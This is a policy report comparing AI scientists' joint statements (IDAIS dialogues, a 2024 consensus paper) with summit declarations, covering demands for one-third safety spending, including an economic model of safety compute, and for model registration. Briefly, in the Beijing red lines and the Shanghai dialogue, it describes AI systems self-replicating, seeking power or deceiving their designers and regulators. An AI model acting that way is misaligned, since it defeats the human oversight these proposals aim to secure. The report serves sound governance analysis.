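# Scientists' demands that AI summit declarations left out

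## The scientists' statements and the summit texts

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four international summits on artificial intelligence (AI): at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. At each summit, the attending governments endorsed a declaration of what they agreed on and meant to do next. Over the same years, leading AI researchers from China and the West wrote joint statements addressed to governments and to the companies that build frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models of their day.

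The declarations include some of what the researchers asked for. The signatories of the first joint statement, for instance, wanted a global network of safety research institutions, and a day after its release governments resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. Five other demands, spread across more than one of the researchers' documents, appear in no declaration. Researchers asked developers and public funders to spend one third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety. They asked governments to register advanced models and be ready to license the most dangerous ones, to hold developers liable for foreseeable harm, and to have legal duties start at a set amount of computing power. They also wanted dangerous systems shut down by law, with access to world markets used to make countries comply.

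### The dialogues and the consensus paper

Most of the demands come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings where researchers from rival countries agree on recommendations without a mandate from their governments. Foreign-policy specialists call this Track II diplomacy, to distinguish it from talks between officials. IDAIS lists four dialogues, each of which ended in a joint statement. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

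The first dialogue took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. It was convened by Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group based at Berkeley, was a partner in the meeting. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the statement in English and Chinese and lists its 19 signatories. Not all of them are scientists; Sana Khareghani, for example, once headed the UK Government Office for Artificial Intelligence.

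The organisers released the Ditchley statement on 31 October, one day before the Bletchley summit opened. The scientists had met at Ditchley earlier that month, and their meeting was not part of the governments' summit. The close dates and similar names have led to at least one mix-up. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article for Noema Magazine, Gardels places the first dialogue at Bletchley Park.

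A wider group gathered in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed this time, as did several people from Chinese industry, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names five red lines, behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should have. A system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, give substantial help to people designing weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its designers and regulators about any of this. On the second day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the organisers.

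The third dialogue took place in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024 and produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Its signatories included Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland, Sam Bowman of the AI company Anthropic, and Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's Infocomm and Media Development Authority, a government agency. The statement credits the first two summits with the founding of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models and help to set standards. It then says that "states must go further than they do today", so the scientists saw a gap between the summit texts and their own. The fourth dialogue, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, dealt with AI systems that deceive the people in charge of them.

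The remaining demands come from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), an academic paper that describes the dangers its authors expect from advanced AI and lays out a plan of research and regulation. They first circulated it as a preprint in October 2023, and *Science* published it on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. Four of the 25 authors held posts at Chinese universities, and a few came from outside computer science, such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The authors call it a consensus paper, but the consensus is only among themselves. Only six of them also signed the Ditchley statement, so a demand in the paper is not necessarily a demand of the dialogues.

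### Which text contains which demand

The distribution is more uneven than the phrase "scientists' demands" suggests. For Shanghai, the last column follows the organisers' summary of the statement.

| Demand | Ditchley, Oct 2023 | Beijing, Mar 2024 | Consensus paper, May 2024 | Venice, Sept 2024 | Shanghai, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third of AI R&D spending for safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | "A significant fraction" (a third in one published version) | No |
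| Registration of advanced models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Licensing, by name | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Developers must show that a system is safe | Yes, to regulators | Yes | Yes, with safety cases | Yes, with safety cases | Yes, in general terms |
| Liability for foreseeable harm | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| What triggers the duties | Capability | Compute or capability | Capability | Capability | None given |
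| Shutdown | Yes, of all copies | Not by name | Power to halt development and deployment | Automatic, as a technical safeguard | No |
| Market access as a sanction | No | Yes, with an international audit | No | Yes, as an example | No |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within a set limit.

Only the consensus paper explicitly calls for licensing and liability; neither term occurs in the Ditchley or Beijing statement. Bengio and colleagues write that governments "must be prepared to license" the development of exceptionally capable systems, and that regulators should hold developers and owners "legally accountable" for harms that they could reasonably foresee and prevent. The Ditchley statement comes close to licensing. Its signatories wanted developers to demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that a system will not cross a red line,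 and the Chinese version, unlike the English, says that developers do so to obtain the regulator's approval. No IDAIS meeting endorsed liability or anything similar, so governments that left it out of a declaration were omitting a proposal made by the consensus paper's 25 authors but not by the dialogues.

The trigger for legal duties changed between the first dialogue and the second. At Ditchley the signatories wanted registration for models "above a certain capability threshold", which requires someone to measure what a model can do. In Beijing they asked for the registration of models and training runs above "compute or capability thresholds". Compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Bengio and colleagues want strict rules to take effect when AI reaches certain capability milestones. They also want regulators to monitor the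 use of supercomputers, but they do not tie the start of any duty to an amount of compute. Compute as a trigger therefore appears only in a single phrase of the Beijing statement, which makes it, along with liability, the most thinly documented of the five demands.

The demands for mandatory shutdown and for conditional market access also come from different statements. The Ditchley signatories demanded the immediate termination of any system that crosses a red line, including all its copies, and did not mention markets. In Beijing the scientists proposed that a country's access to global markets should depend on whether its regulations meet global standards, "as determined by an international audit". They no longer named termination, and wrote instead of "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". By Venice, market access had become one example of a penalty that states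 might use, and shutdown had become a run-time check that switches off a model when someone operates it outside its intended setting. The scientists never wrote a single rule that backed mandatory shutdown with market access, but it is a fair reading of the series as a whole, since the Venice signatories refer back to the Beijing red lines.

The two published versions of the Venice statement differ on the spending share. In the copy held by AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policy documents, new research funds "should scale to a significant fraction" of global spending on AI R&D. In the version Gardels prints, the funds eventually reach a third. The two may be successive drafts, though neither publication mentions any. In both versions, states, philanthropists and companies contribute to independent funds, whereas under the Ditchley demand each leading developer commits a third of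 its own budget.

Most of the scientists' earlier demands were absent by the Shanghai meeting. According to IDAIS, the signatories called for safety assurance from developers, with evaluations and monitoring before and after release; verifiable global red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards; and systems that are safe by design. The earlier statements had also called for red lines and for developers to show that their systems were safe. The organisers' summary includes no spending share, registration, licensing, liability, compute threshold or market sanction. These omissions are weak evidence that the scientists had changed their minds, because the meeting had a narrower subject and many of the signatories had also signed the earlier texts.

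IDAIS issued no statement in 2026. The organisers had announced a fifth dialogue for early that year on the page *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, but their list of statements ends with Shanghai. Many of the same researchers signed other appeals. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reported that in September 2025 more than 200 people asked for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", without specifying what the lines should be. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a research agenda rather than an appeal.

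In an October 2026 letter, around 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to oversee how developers contain models capable of cyberattacks. They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The letter proposes a registry of security incidents but does not revive the demand to register models.

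### The declarations and the company commitments

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists both the United States and China among them, and New Zealand joined a year later. The governments accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They said developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and they resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. They made few commitments to each other on regulation, agreeing to build "respective risk-based policies" and collaborate as appropriate, while recognising that approaches may differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks.

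The next day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, met the heads of leading AI companies and agreed on a plan for testing new models before and after release, which the UK government set out in *Safety Testing* (2023). On 21 May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration and its annex on cooperation in safety science, the Seoul Statement of Intent. On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative endorsed a longer Ministerial Statement. China was in neither group. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three documents.

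The Ministerial Statement comes closest of the summit texts to the scientists' thinking. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

Sixteen companies made their own pledges in Seoul, and governments noted them in the Seoul Declaration. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu among the signatories. Zhipu's chief executive had signed the Beijing statement ten weeks before. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds beyond which it would regard a risk as intolerable, and "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not bring below them. Governments may give input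 on the thresholds, but the companies set them and judge whether a model has crossed one.

The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 had a broader agenda, with access to AI, jobs and energy use near the top. Nearly sixty states, including China, India and France, signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), along with international organisations and a few private bodies. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The statement has one short paragraph on safety, in which the participants commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". It does not include the threshold proposals that ministers in Seoul had hoped for.

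The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi a year later, had more endorsers than any earlier summit declaration. Eighty-seven countries, the EU and a UN agency for agricultural development endorsed it, and this time the United States, the United Kingdom and China were all among them. Its wording is very mild. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, and the passage on security recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and "appropriate policy frameworks".

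None of these documents legally binds a government or a company. They contain no ratification procedure and no penalty for signatories that ignore them, and their typical verbs are "resolve", "encourage", "recognise" and "take note". The companies describe their own commitments as voluntary and reserve the right to change their approach if they explain the change publicly. Governments could therefore have included any of the five demands in a declaration without creating a legal duty, which makes the omissions harder to explain by legal caution alone.

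### Adopted, weakened or absent

This report classifies each demand as adopted, weakened or absent. A demand is *adopted* if a summit declaration contains the measure together with the feature that makes it measurable or binding, such as the one-third figure or the legal duty to register. It is *weakened* if only an unquantified or voluntary version appears, either in a declaration or in the company commitments that governments noted in Seoul. It is *absent* if no version appears in either. Chairs' summaries do not count, because the host writes them and the other governments do not endorse them.

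The red line on self-replication is not one of the five demands, but it is a useful test case. In Beijing the scientists wanted to prohibit any system that can replicate or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Ten weeks later the ministers in Seoul recognised that severe risks could arise from autonomous replication "without explicit human approval or permission". The wording is strikingly similar, but the ministers only acknowledged a risk and mentioned appropriate safeguards, so the demand counts as weakened. The similarity does not prove influence, and the two documents do not show whether the officials who drafted the Seoul text had seen the Beijing statement.

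A demand's absence is even harder to interpret. A declaration records what every endorsing government could agree on, but not who proposed what, what earlier drafts said or who objected. A demand may be missing because negotiators debated and rejected it, because nobody proposed it, because one delegation out of 29 refused, or because governments thought it belonged in domestic law. For the Ditchley statement, timing alone could explain much of the absence. The scientists released it on 31 October 2023 and governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration the next day, which left almost no time to act on it. The Beijing statement, by contrast, was public for more than two months before the Seoul summit. Showing that governments rejected a demand would require an earlier draft that contained it, a record of the talks, or a participant's account.

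The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) partially records what the Bletchley declaration left out, listing eight "more ambitious policies" that participants discussed. Several participants expected that governments would eventually have to put the existing voluntary commitments on a legal or regulatory footing. One suggestion was that, in certain circumstances, developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it, and that the model should be presumed dangerous until they did. This rule could apply to current models or only to models that reached a capability threshold. Participants also discussed government testing early in a training run, limits on how often a system may fail or surprise its operators, and an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure.

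So participants did raise the idea behind the Ditchley demand for proof of safety, as well as a narrower idea related to mandatory shutdown. The hosts do not name the speakers, and any of the roughly 150 attendees from governments, companies, universities and civil society could have made a suggestion on the list. The hosts also do not report that anyone voted these ideas down. They say the participants agreed to return to them at the summits in South Korea and France, and the ministers did take up thresholds in Seoul.

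The eight policies do not include a spending share, a register of models, liability, a compute threshold or a market sanction. Nothing in the list indicates that anyone at Bletchley raised them, but it is the host's brief summary of two days of talks, so they may still have been discussed.

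## One third of AI research and development spending for safety

This is the only one of the five demands that includes a number. By the time governments met in Seoul, researchers had asked for one third in three separate texts, but no summit declaration sets any share. The scientists' versions of the demand differ in who would pay and what the money would fund.

### Four versions of the demand

At Ditchley, the signatories asked leading AI developers for a "minimum spending commitment" to safety of one third of their AI R&D. The Chinese version, which CHAI published with the English one, specifies one third of R&D funds for safety research. The signatories wanted governments to make registration and audits compulsory, but they asked the companies themselves to commit to the spending. They also called on government agencies to fund research on AI safety and governance at universities and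 non-profit organisations "in at least the same proportion", which presumably means a third of what those agencies spend on AI research.

The Beijing version that IDAIS issued is shorter. The signatories propose visiting-researcher programmes and safety conferences, say the field needs more funding, and call on developers and government funders to invest at least a third of their AI R&D budgets in safety. They no longer mention governance research, universities or non-profits in this passage, so a government could have met the Beijing target by funding its own laboratories or a company's.

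Bengio and colleagues address "major tech companies and public funders" and want the money to cover more. Their list of research problems includes overseeing systems that produce false but convincing output, robustness in unfamiliar situations, understanding the inner workings of models, testing for dangerous capabilities, and defending against misuse. It also includes work on bias and on the values of the many populations AI will affect, and they mention "ethical use" alongside safety in the sentence that gives the one-third figure. Besides research grants, they suggest that governments offer prizes and advance market commitments, in which a funder promises to buy something before it exists.

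The same authors describe a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", but a company that spends a third of its R&D budget on safety and the rest on capabilities still spends twice as much on capabilities. They may have meant only that the two sums should be of the same order of magnitude. Or they may have assumed that some R&D, such as product design, serves neither purpose, in which case safety and capabilities could each get a third.

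By the Venice meeting, the scientists had moved the target from company budgets to independent global funds. The one-third figure appears only in the version that Gardels prints, in which the funds would reach it "eventually". Neither published version sets a date or requires any particular company or state to pay a third of anything. But the Venice plan is stricter than the Ditchley one in that the money would leave the companies' control. In a summary paragraph of the copy held by AGORA, the IDAIS signatories name only governments and philanthropists as funders, to keep the research independent, though they later include corporations. Part of the money would go to methods for checking what developers and other states claim about their systems.

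### Why a third

None of these texts includes a calculation of the one-third figure. Bengio and colleagues support it with a single citation, and the dialogue statements give no source for it. In his comment for the press release, Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the Ditchley conveners, called on governments and companies to "invest heavily" in safety research and engineering but gave no number.

Bengio and colleagues argue that spending should rise. Developers can improve capabilities by training bigger models with more computing power, they write, but this does not solve safety problems, and some get worse as models grow. Researchers have done comparatively little work on many of these problems, so more money may well bring progress. Without that progress, a developer has to choose between building something unsafe and falling behind a rival who accepts the risk. Bengio and colleagues also think that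 being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. These arguments support a large increase, but they do not show why the share should be a third rather than a fifth or a half.

The Ditchley signatories add that AI safety is a "global public good". A public good benefits people who have not paid for it. A company that finds a better way to test models bears the whole cost, while its competitors and the public share the gain, so each company has a reason to spend too little. A common minimum helps because no developer loses ground if all of them spend the same share. This is probably the best reply to the objection that the number is arbitrary, since a common minimum works only if everyone accepts it, and a simple fraction is easier to agree on than a formula. Still, if a tenth would have been enough, the scientists were asking companies to divert a great deal of money from work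 that people also value.

Bengio and colleagues support the demand with only one statistic, an estimate from earlier work that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. If spending were divided in the same proportion, safety's share would have had to grow 11 to 33 times to reach a third. But publication counts are a poor measure of spending, because one paper may take a student a few months while another needs a training run that costs millions, and companies do not publish everything they do. The estimate also covers the whole field, whereas the demand concerns particular developers and funders. It is fair evidence that safety was a small part of AI research when the scientists wrote, but much weaker evidence of how far any one company was from spending a third.

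### What governments and companies promised instead

The governments that met company heads on the second day at Bletchley came closest to meeting the part of the demand that covers public spending. According to the chair's statement, which the UK government published, they planned to invest in the public sector's ability to test models and study their safety, "depending on their circumstances". The UK contributed by founding its AI Safety Institute. The statement gives no amount, and each government could decide whether its circumstances allowed any spending. The statement is also not a declaration, although leaders acknowledged it in one of the Seoul documents.

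In Seoul the leaders supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes and research programmes, but did not mention funding for them. The next day, in paragraph 2.1 of the statement that the Australian government reproduces, the ministers recognised that governments have a role in prioritising "financial investment, R&D, and workforce development for AI innovation", and also in considering governance frameworks. This is the only reference to investment in the three documents that governments endorsed in Seoul, and it appears under the heading "Innovation". The ministers' section on safety has six paragraphs, none of which mentions funding.

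The companies went a little further. In the commitments that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced, they promise to "continually invest" in their ability to assess risks, set thresholds and reduce dangers, and to give "sufficient resources" to the internal bodies responsible for this work. They also commit to prioritising research on the risks their models pose to society. Each company decides what is sufficient. A developer could spend 1 percent of its R&D budget on safety, raise the sum slightly every year, and still be investing continually. It could also keep most of the promise by hiring people to test its models, without researching the harder problems on the scientists' list.

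Zhipu AI joined these commitments, which contain no figure, although its chief executive had signed the Beijing call for a third of AI research and development spending to go to safety.

Under this report's test, the demand counts as weakened because a voluntary version, without a figure, appears in commitments that governments noted. It only barely qualifies, since the one-third figure was most of the demand's content. Governments could also have adopted the part that applied to them, without asking anything of industry, by setting aside a third of public AI research grants for safety.

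### What counts as safety work, and who checks

Requiring any share of spending to go to safety means someone has to decide which work counts as safety. For example, a company might strengthen its computer security so that nobody can steal an unreleased model. The Seoul signatories list this among their safety practices, and it does keep a dangerous model away from criminals. But it also protects the company's most valuable property, so the company would presumably have paid for it anyway. A developer that has to reach a third would want to count this spending.

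Other work makes a model both safer and better. The Ditchley signatories wanted systems that are "demonstrably aligned with their designer's intent" and robust against rare failures. Customers also want models that follow instructions and seldom break down. Relabelling is therefore hard to prevent even when accountants are honest, and a company under pressure could reach its target largely by renaming projects. Tax authorities have to draw a similar line when companies claim research credits, which suggests that drawing it is possible but contentious. Publishing results would also help outsiders judge a project.

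It also matters whether the share is measured in money or computing power. Compute is easier to measure than how much of a salary pays for safety work, and it is often a laboratory's scarcest resource. But if Bengio and colleagues are right that bigger training runs will not solve the main safety problems, some of the best safety work needs skilled people more than compute. A share measured in compute would miss that work and might encourage a laboratory to run large experiments just to meet the target.

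The share of a developer's compute spending that goes to research and development (R&D) also changes over time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites estimates that OpenAI's R&D share was about three quarters in 2024 and about half in 2025. A third of R&D compute would therefore have been about 25 percent of the total in 2024 and 17 percent in 2025. A developer whose sales grow quickly could meet the same target while devoting a shrinking share of its total compute to safety.

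The scientists did not say who should audit the spending share. They asked for outside audits of developers' security and model safety, and in Beijing they also asked for audits of national regulations, but they did not ask for audits of research budgets. As the section on computing power explains, cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or serving users, but it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. Laboratories may not keep the accounts an auditor would need, either. Gan quotes a stock-market filing of October 2026 in which Anthropic describes its compute as a single pool that it assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

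### OpenAI's pledge and Anthropic's figure

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, three months before the Ditchley statement. It said it would devote 20 percent of the compute it had already secured to superintelligence alignment, the problem of making systems far more capable than people act as people intend, over the four years to July 2027. Unlike a third of research and development spending, this was a share of a fixed stock. If a company's compute doubles every year, a fifth of today's stock is only a fortieth of the stock it will have in three years. The pledge also covered only one research problem. OpenAI disbanded the team working on that problem in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned.

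Anthropic has released a measurement instead of a target, estimating in September 2026 that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, according to Gan. The figure is a more direct measure than a count of publications, but it is less than a fifth of what the scientists wanted. Anthropic measured only one week, relied on what it calls best-effort labels, and decided for itself what to label as safety. The figure also leaves out salaries, so the share of the company's research money that goes to safety could be higher or lower.

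Gan reports from the filing that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If half of that had gone to research, 6 percent of the research spending would have been about $170 million for the quarter, and a third would have been about $930 million.

### Where the compute would come from

A laboratory that devotes a larger share of its compute to safety has less for other work. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed US regulations that address this. According to Gan's summary, developers would have to reserve minimum shares of their compute for customers and for transparent safety research, accept limits on the model they use for research, and stay under a monthly risk ceiling. Because customers and safety research would both have guaranteed minimums, the cuts would fall mainly on capability research.

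Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model to examine whether that is the right place to cut. His reference laboratory gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, so safety gets about 9 percent of research compute. Raising that share to one third by taking compute from capability research would require giving safety about 18 percent of the laboratory's total compute. Taking it from customers instead would require 25 percent, because total research compute would also grow.

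| Allocation (percent of all compute) | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Safety as a share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference laboratory | 50 | 5 | 45 | 9% |
| One third, taken from capability research | 36.7 | 18.3 | 45 | 33% |
| One third, taken from customers | 50 | 25 | 25 | 33% |
| Gan's best constant rule | 50 | 14.8 | 35.2 | 23% |
| Gan's best two-stage rule, early stage | 50 | 25.8 | 24.2 | 34% |
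| Gan's best two-stage rule, late stage | 50 | 5 | 45 | 9% |

Gan does not test a one-third rule. The two one-third rows and the last column are calculated from his shares, and his own rules are the ones for the case where customers can use any compute that research frees up.

The model covers a period of rapid progress that begins when AI can take over coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, with the laboratory's compute doubling every six months. Gan assumes that the reference laboratory has a 75 percent chance of losing control of its AI during this period, an irreversible catastrophe. Some of this risk builds up with every month that a capable model is in use, and the rest comes with each step to a stronger model, however fast the laboratory takes it.

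Safety research reduces both by adding to a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the danger at any moment by e^(−S). Half of the learning in the reference laboratory happens without dedicated compute, for example through studying models already in use. The other half depends on the safety share, s, with diminishing returns, so the speed of learning relative to the reference is ½ + ½√(s/5), where s is in percent. Doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth. At 25 percent, learning is 62 percent faster than at the reference share of 5 percent.

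The objection that safety research cannot absorb a third of the budget relies on diminishing returns of this kind. Returns diminish steeply in Gan's model, but the extra compute still reduces the risk considerably, because knowledge gained in one month reduces the danger in every later month. Moving 14.8 points of compute from customers to safety throughout lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent, and moving about 31 points lowers it to 41 percent. Giving safety a third of the budget, again by taking compute from customers, falls between the two. These results depend on an assumed learning curve, because nobody has measured how much danger a unit of safety research removes. To set how productive safety research is, Gan started from the AI Futures Project's judgment that the risk would be 40 percent if developers had to make safety cases, and he chose to treat that regime as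 a 12-month pause at the start.

If the compute comes from customers, they get less service during the 18 months, but every new capability arrives on time. Under Gan's formula, reducing customers' share of compute from 45 to 25 points removes about a quarter of the value they would have received in that period, more than twice the 11.5 percent loss that his main scenario allows. If the compute comes from capability research, the period ends about 1.8 months later. Customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that research will release when it finishes.

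Whether taking compute from customers or slowing capability research does more harm depends mostly on how much of the released compute customers can use. Gan finds a break-even point at 63.5 percent of all compute. If customers will use more than that once the work is complete, taking the extra safety compute from them does less harm. If they will use less, the laboratory should slow capability research too. When the laboratory takes much more compute from customers for safety, each further unit hurts them more, and slowing research eventually does less harm in either case.

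The answer depends heavily on inputs that nobody knows well. When capability research uses more than 64 percent of the laboratory's compute, slowing it is always the cheaper option. By Gan's reading of the filing, paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73 percent for everything else. He concludes that on these accounts a company like Anthropic should fund extra safety out of capability research. But that remainder includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share may be below 64 percent. On the 2025 accounts, the remainder was at least 62 percent, which would not have settled the matter. The break-even point also ranges from 43 percent to 240 percent when Gan changes how quickly additional service loses its value to customers, and a value above 100 percent means that the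 money should always come from research.

The risk figures are conditional in the same way. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan shows what follows from such judgments without endorsing them as estimates. When he starts from 25 percent, his best customer-funded rule lowers the risk to 14 percent and the break-even point does not change. The model contains a single laboratory with no motives of its own and a regulator that can see exactly how the laboratory uses its compute. It therefore cannot be used to study relabelling, which a real regulator would have to worry about most.

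Gan does examine safety research that also raises capability. He has the regulator fix an allocation before knowing which of 13 versions of the technology is the true one, then compares the result with what a fully informed regulator would have achieved. Where safety work has no effect on capability, risk is at most 0.15 percentage points higher than under the informed regulator in the main scenario. Where it does have an effect, the difference can reach 5.9 points, because safety work that speeds up capability research makes the rule cheaper for customers, and an informed regulator would have used the savings to buy more safety. In this model, the overlap is therefore not a reason to spend less on safety.

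### A fixed share or a changing one

The scientists asked for the same fraction every year, and Gan's results give a reason to doubt that design. His better rules spend heavily on safety at the start and cut back later, because early knowledge protects against all the danger still to come and customers have less to lose while models are weaker. The best two-stage rule gives safety about a third of research compute until roughly month 12 of the 18, then returns it to 9 percent. This lowers the risk to 52 percent, while the constant rule lowers it to 58 percent with the same total loss to customers. The early share is close to the scientists' third by coincidence, because of the assumed inputs, and does not support their number. Spending more later can be better if safety research becomes much more productive as models improve.

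Other proposals would make the shift depend on events. IFP, a think tank that works on innovation policy, suggests identifying the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for them. Policy would then encourage companies that cross the threshold to move compute and staff to serving customers and building new applications, or to research that makes further automation safer. Such research could improve the models themselves or society's ability to withstand harm. This approach spares companies whose systems are not dangerous a permanent cost, and it fits the view of Bengio and colleagues that strict rules should take effect when AI reaches certain capabilities.

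It also means that the extra safety research starts late. Bengio and colleagues wanted the money spent well before the largest risks appear, because nobody knows how long the research will take or whether it will succeed. A threshold set early in the automation of AI research would be reached near the start of the 18 months when, according to Gan's model, safety spending should be highest. A higher threshold would be reached only after much of that period had passed. The scientists' proposal to spend a fixed third on safety needs no threshold, so a developer could have started in 2023.

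## Registering advanced models with governments

The scientists asked for AI models to be registered with governments in every text from Ditchley to Venice. Developers would have to tell a government about a model and supply specified information about it. Unlike a licence, registration does not require the government's permission. But a government must set up the register, whereas developers can spend more on safety on their own.

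### What each text would have registered

The Ditchley version is the broadest. It recommended registration for the "creation, sale or use" of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives, which are altered copies (IDAIS, 2023). Read literally, this would require a hospital that runs a downloaded model to register, along with the company that trained it. The signatories probably did not want millions of ordinary users to register, but they did not say who should be exempt.

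In Beijing the scientists dropped sale, use and open-source copies from their registration proposal and added training runs. Training a frontier model can take months, so a government that hears about a run at the start has some time before the model is finished. The IDAIS signatories wanted countries to introduce registration "immediately", a word they used for no other measure in the statement.

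Bengio and colleagues want regulators to require key information on frontier systems and their data sets "throughout their life cycle", so a developer would have to update its entry as the model changed. They do not specify which information is key. No other text mentions data sets. A regulator could use information about them to check, for example, whether a model had learned from papers on dangerous pathogens.

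By the Venice meeting, the IDAIS signatories were treating registration as an obligation between states. They proposed an international body to ensure that every state adopts "a minimal set of effective safety preparedness measures", including registration, disclosure and tripwires, which are warning signs agreed in advance that trigger a response. They did not specify what the register should contain.

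At Ditchley, the scientists' purpose was to give governments "critical and currently missing visibility into emerging risks". In Beijing, they also wanted governments to have "levers" against dangerous models, which registration alone cannot provide.

### How a register would work

None of the four texts includes a form or a procedure, but together they give enough detail to work out what a register would need. A company planning a training run that will cross the threshold should file before the run starts, because a later filing would leave officials little time to react. If the threshold is a capability, the company has to predict what the model will be able to do, whereas for a compute threshold it only needs to know how much compute it plans to use. The section on computing power discusses this difference.

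The first entry would name the company, a contact officials can reach at any hour, the data centre, the planned amount of computation and the main data sources. When training ends, the company would add its test results. The Ditchley signatories also wanted developers to give the authorities their risk assessments, risk-management policies and predictions of how their systems would behave, and a register would be a natural place to keep these. On release, the company would record whether it was publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or only letting customers use the model on the company's servers. Later entries would cover major changes, a sale or the model's withdrawal.

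Officials would then need evidence from outside the register to check that its entries are true and that nobody has failed to register. The Ditchley signatories wanted governments to monitor large data centres. If a data centre ran at full load for two months and no entry matched, an official could ask why. Bengio and colleagues propose legal protection for whistleblowers, so that an employee could safely report an unregistered training run. In Venice, the scientists also called for research into ways for one state to check another's declarations of large training runs.

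With reliable entries, an authority could send auditors to the riskiest models first and respond faster in an emergency. If criminals began using a certain model to attack power stations, officials could look up who runs it and whom to call, instead of telephoning every developer. Registration itself only gives officials the power to penalise those who fail to register. To halt a model, they also need a legal power to give orders to the developer or the data centre, and the "levers" of the Beijing statement must include powers of this sort.

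Registration works least well for models that anyone can download. Once the weights are public, people who don't know about the register can run copies, and officials cannot recall them. Registering such a model is therefore mainly useful before its release.

A register that starts at release or sale misses models that a company uses only internally. Staff may work with a very capable model for months before the public sees it. Registering training runs, as the Beijing signatories proposed, would cover these models if companies complied.

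Filings are also useless if nobody reads them. Bengio and colleagues doubted that governments could quickly build the expertise to evaluate frontier models. A small office that receives hundreds of pages about each model may store them without reviewing them closely.

### From a duty to an encouragement

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments encourage everyone involved in AI to offer "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about how they intend to track dangerous capabilities and reduce the harm from them. This is much weaker than the duty the Ditchley signatories had demanded the day before. The Bletchley wording lets a developer decide what is appropriate in context and whom to inform, and it covers the developer's plans rather than its models. A company could therefore comply by publishing a blog post about its testing methods.

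The Seoul wording is closer to what a register would contain. In the Statement of Intent, which the Australian government reproduces, leaders listed steps they might take towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety, one of which was "the sharing of information about models, including their capabilities, limitations, and risks as appropriate". They seem to have meant sharing between governments and their safety institutes. But a government can share only what it knows, and without a register it depends on what developers choose to tell it.

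The next day, ministers encouraged organisations that develop or deploy AI "to promote accountability and transparency throughout the AI lifecycle". They also recognised their own role in establishing frameworks for managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. Such frameworks could include a register, but this wording leaves out models that a company keeps in-house, whereas the Beijing signatories wanted companies to register those models when training began.

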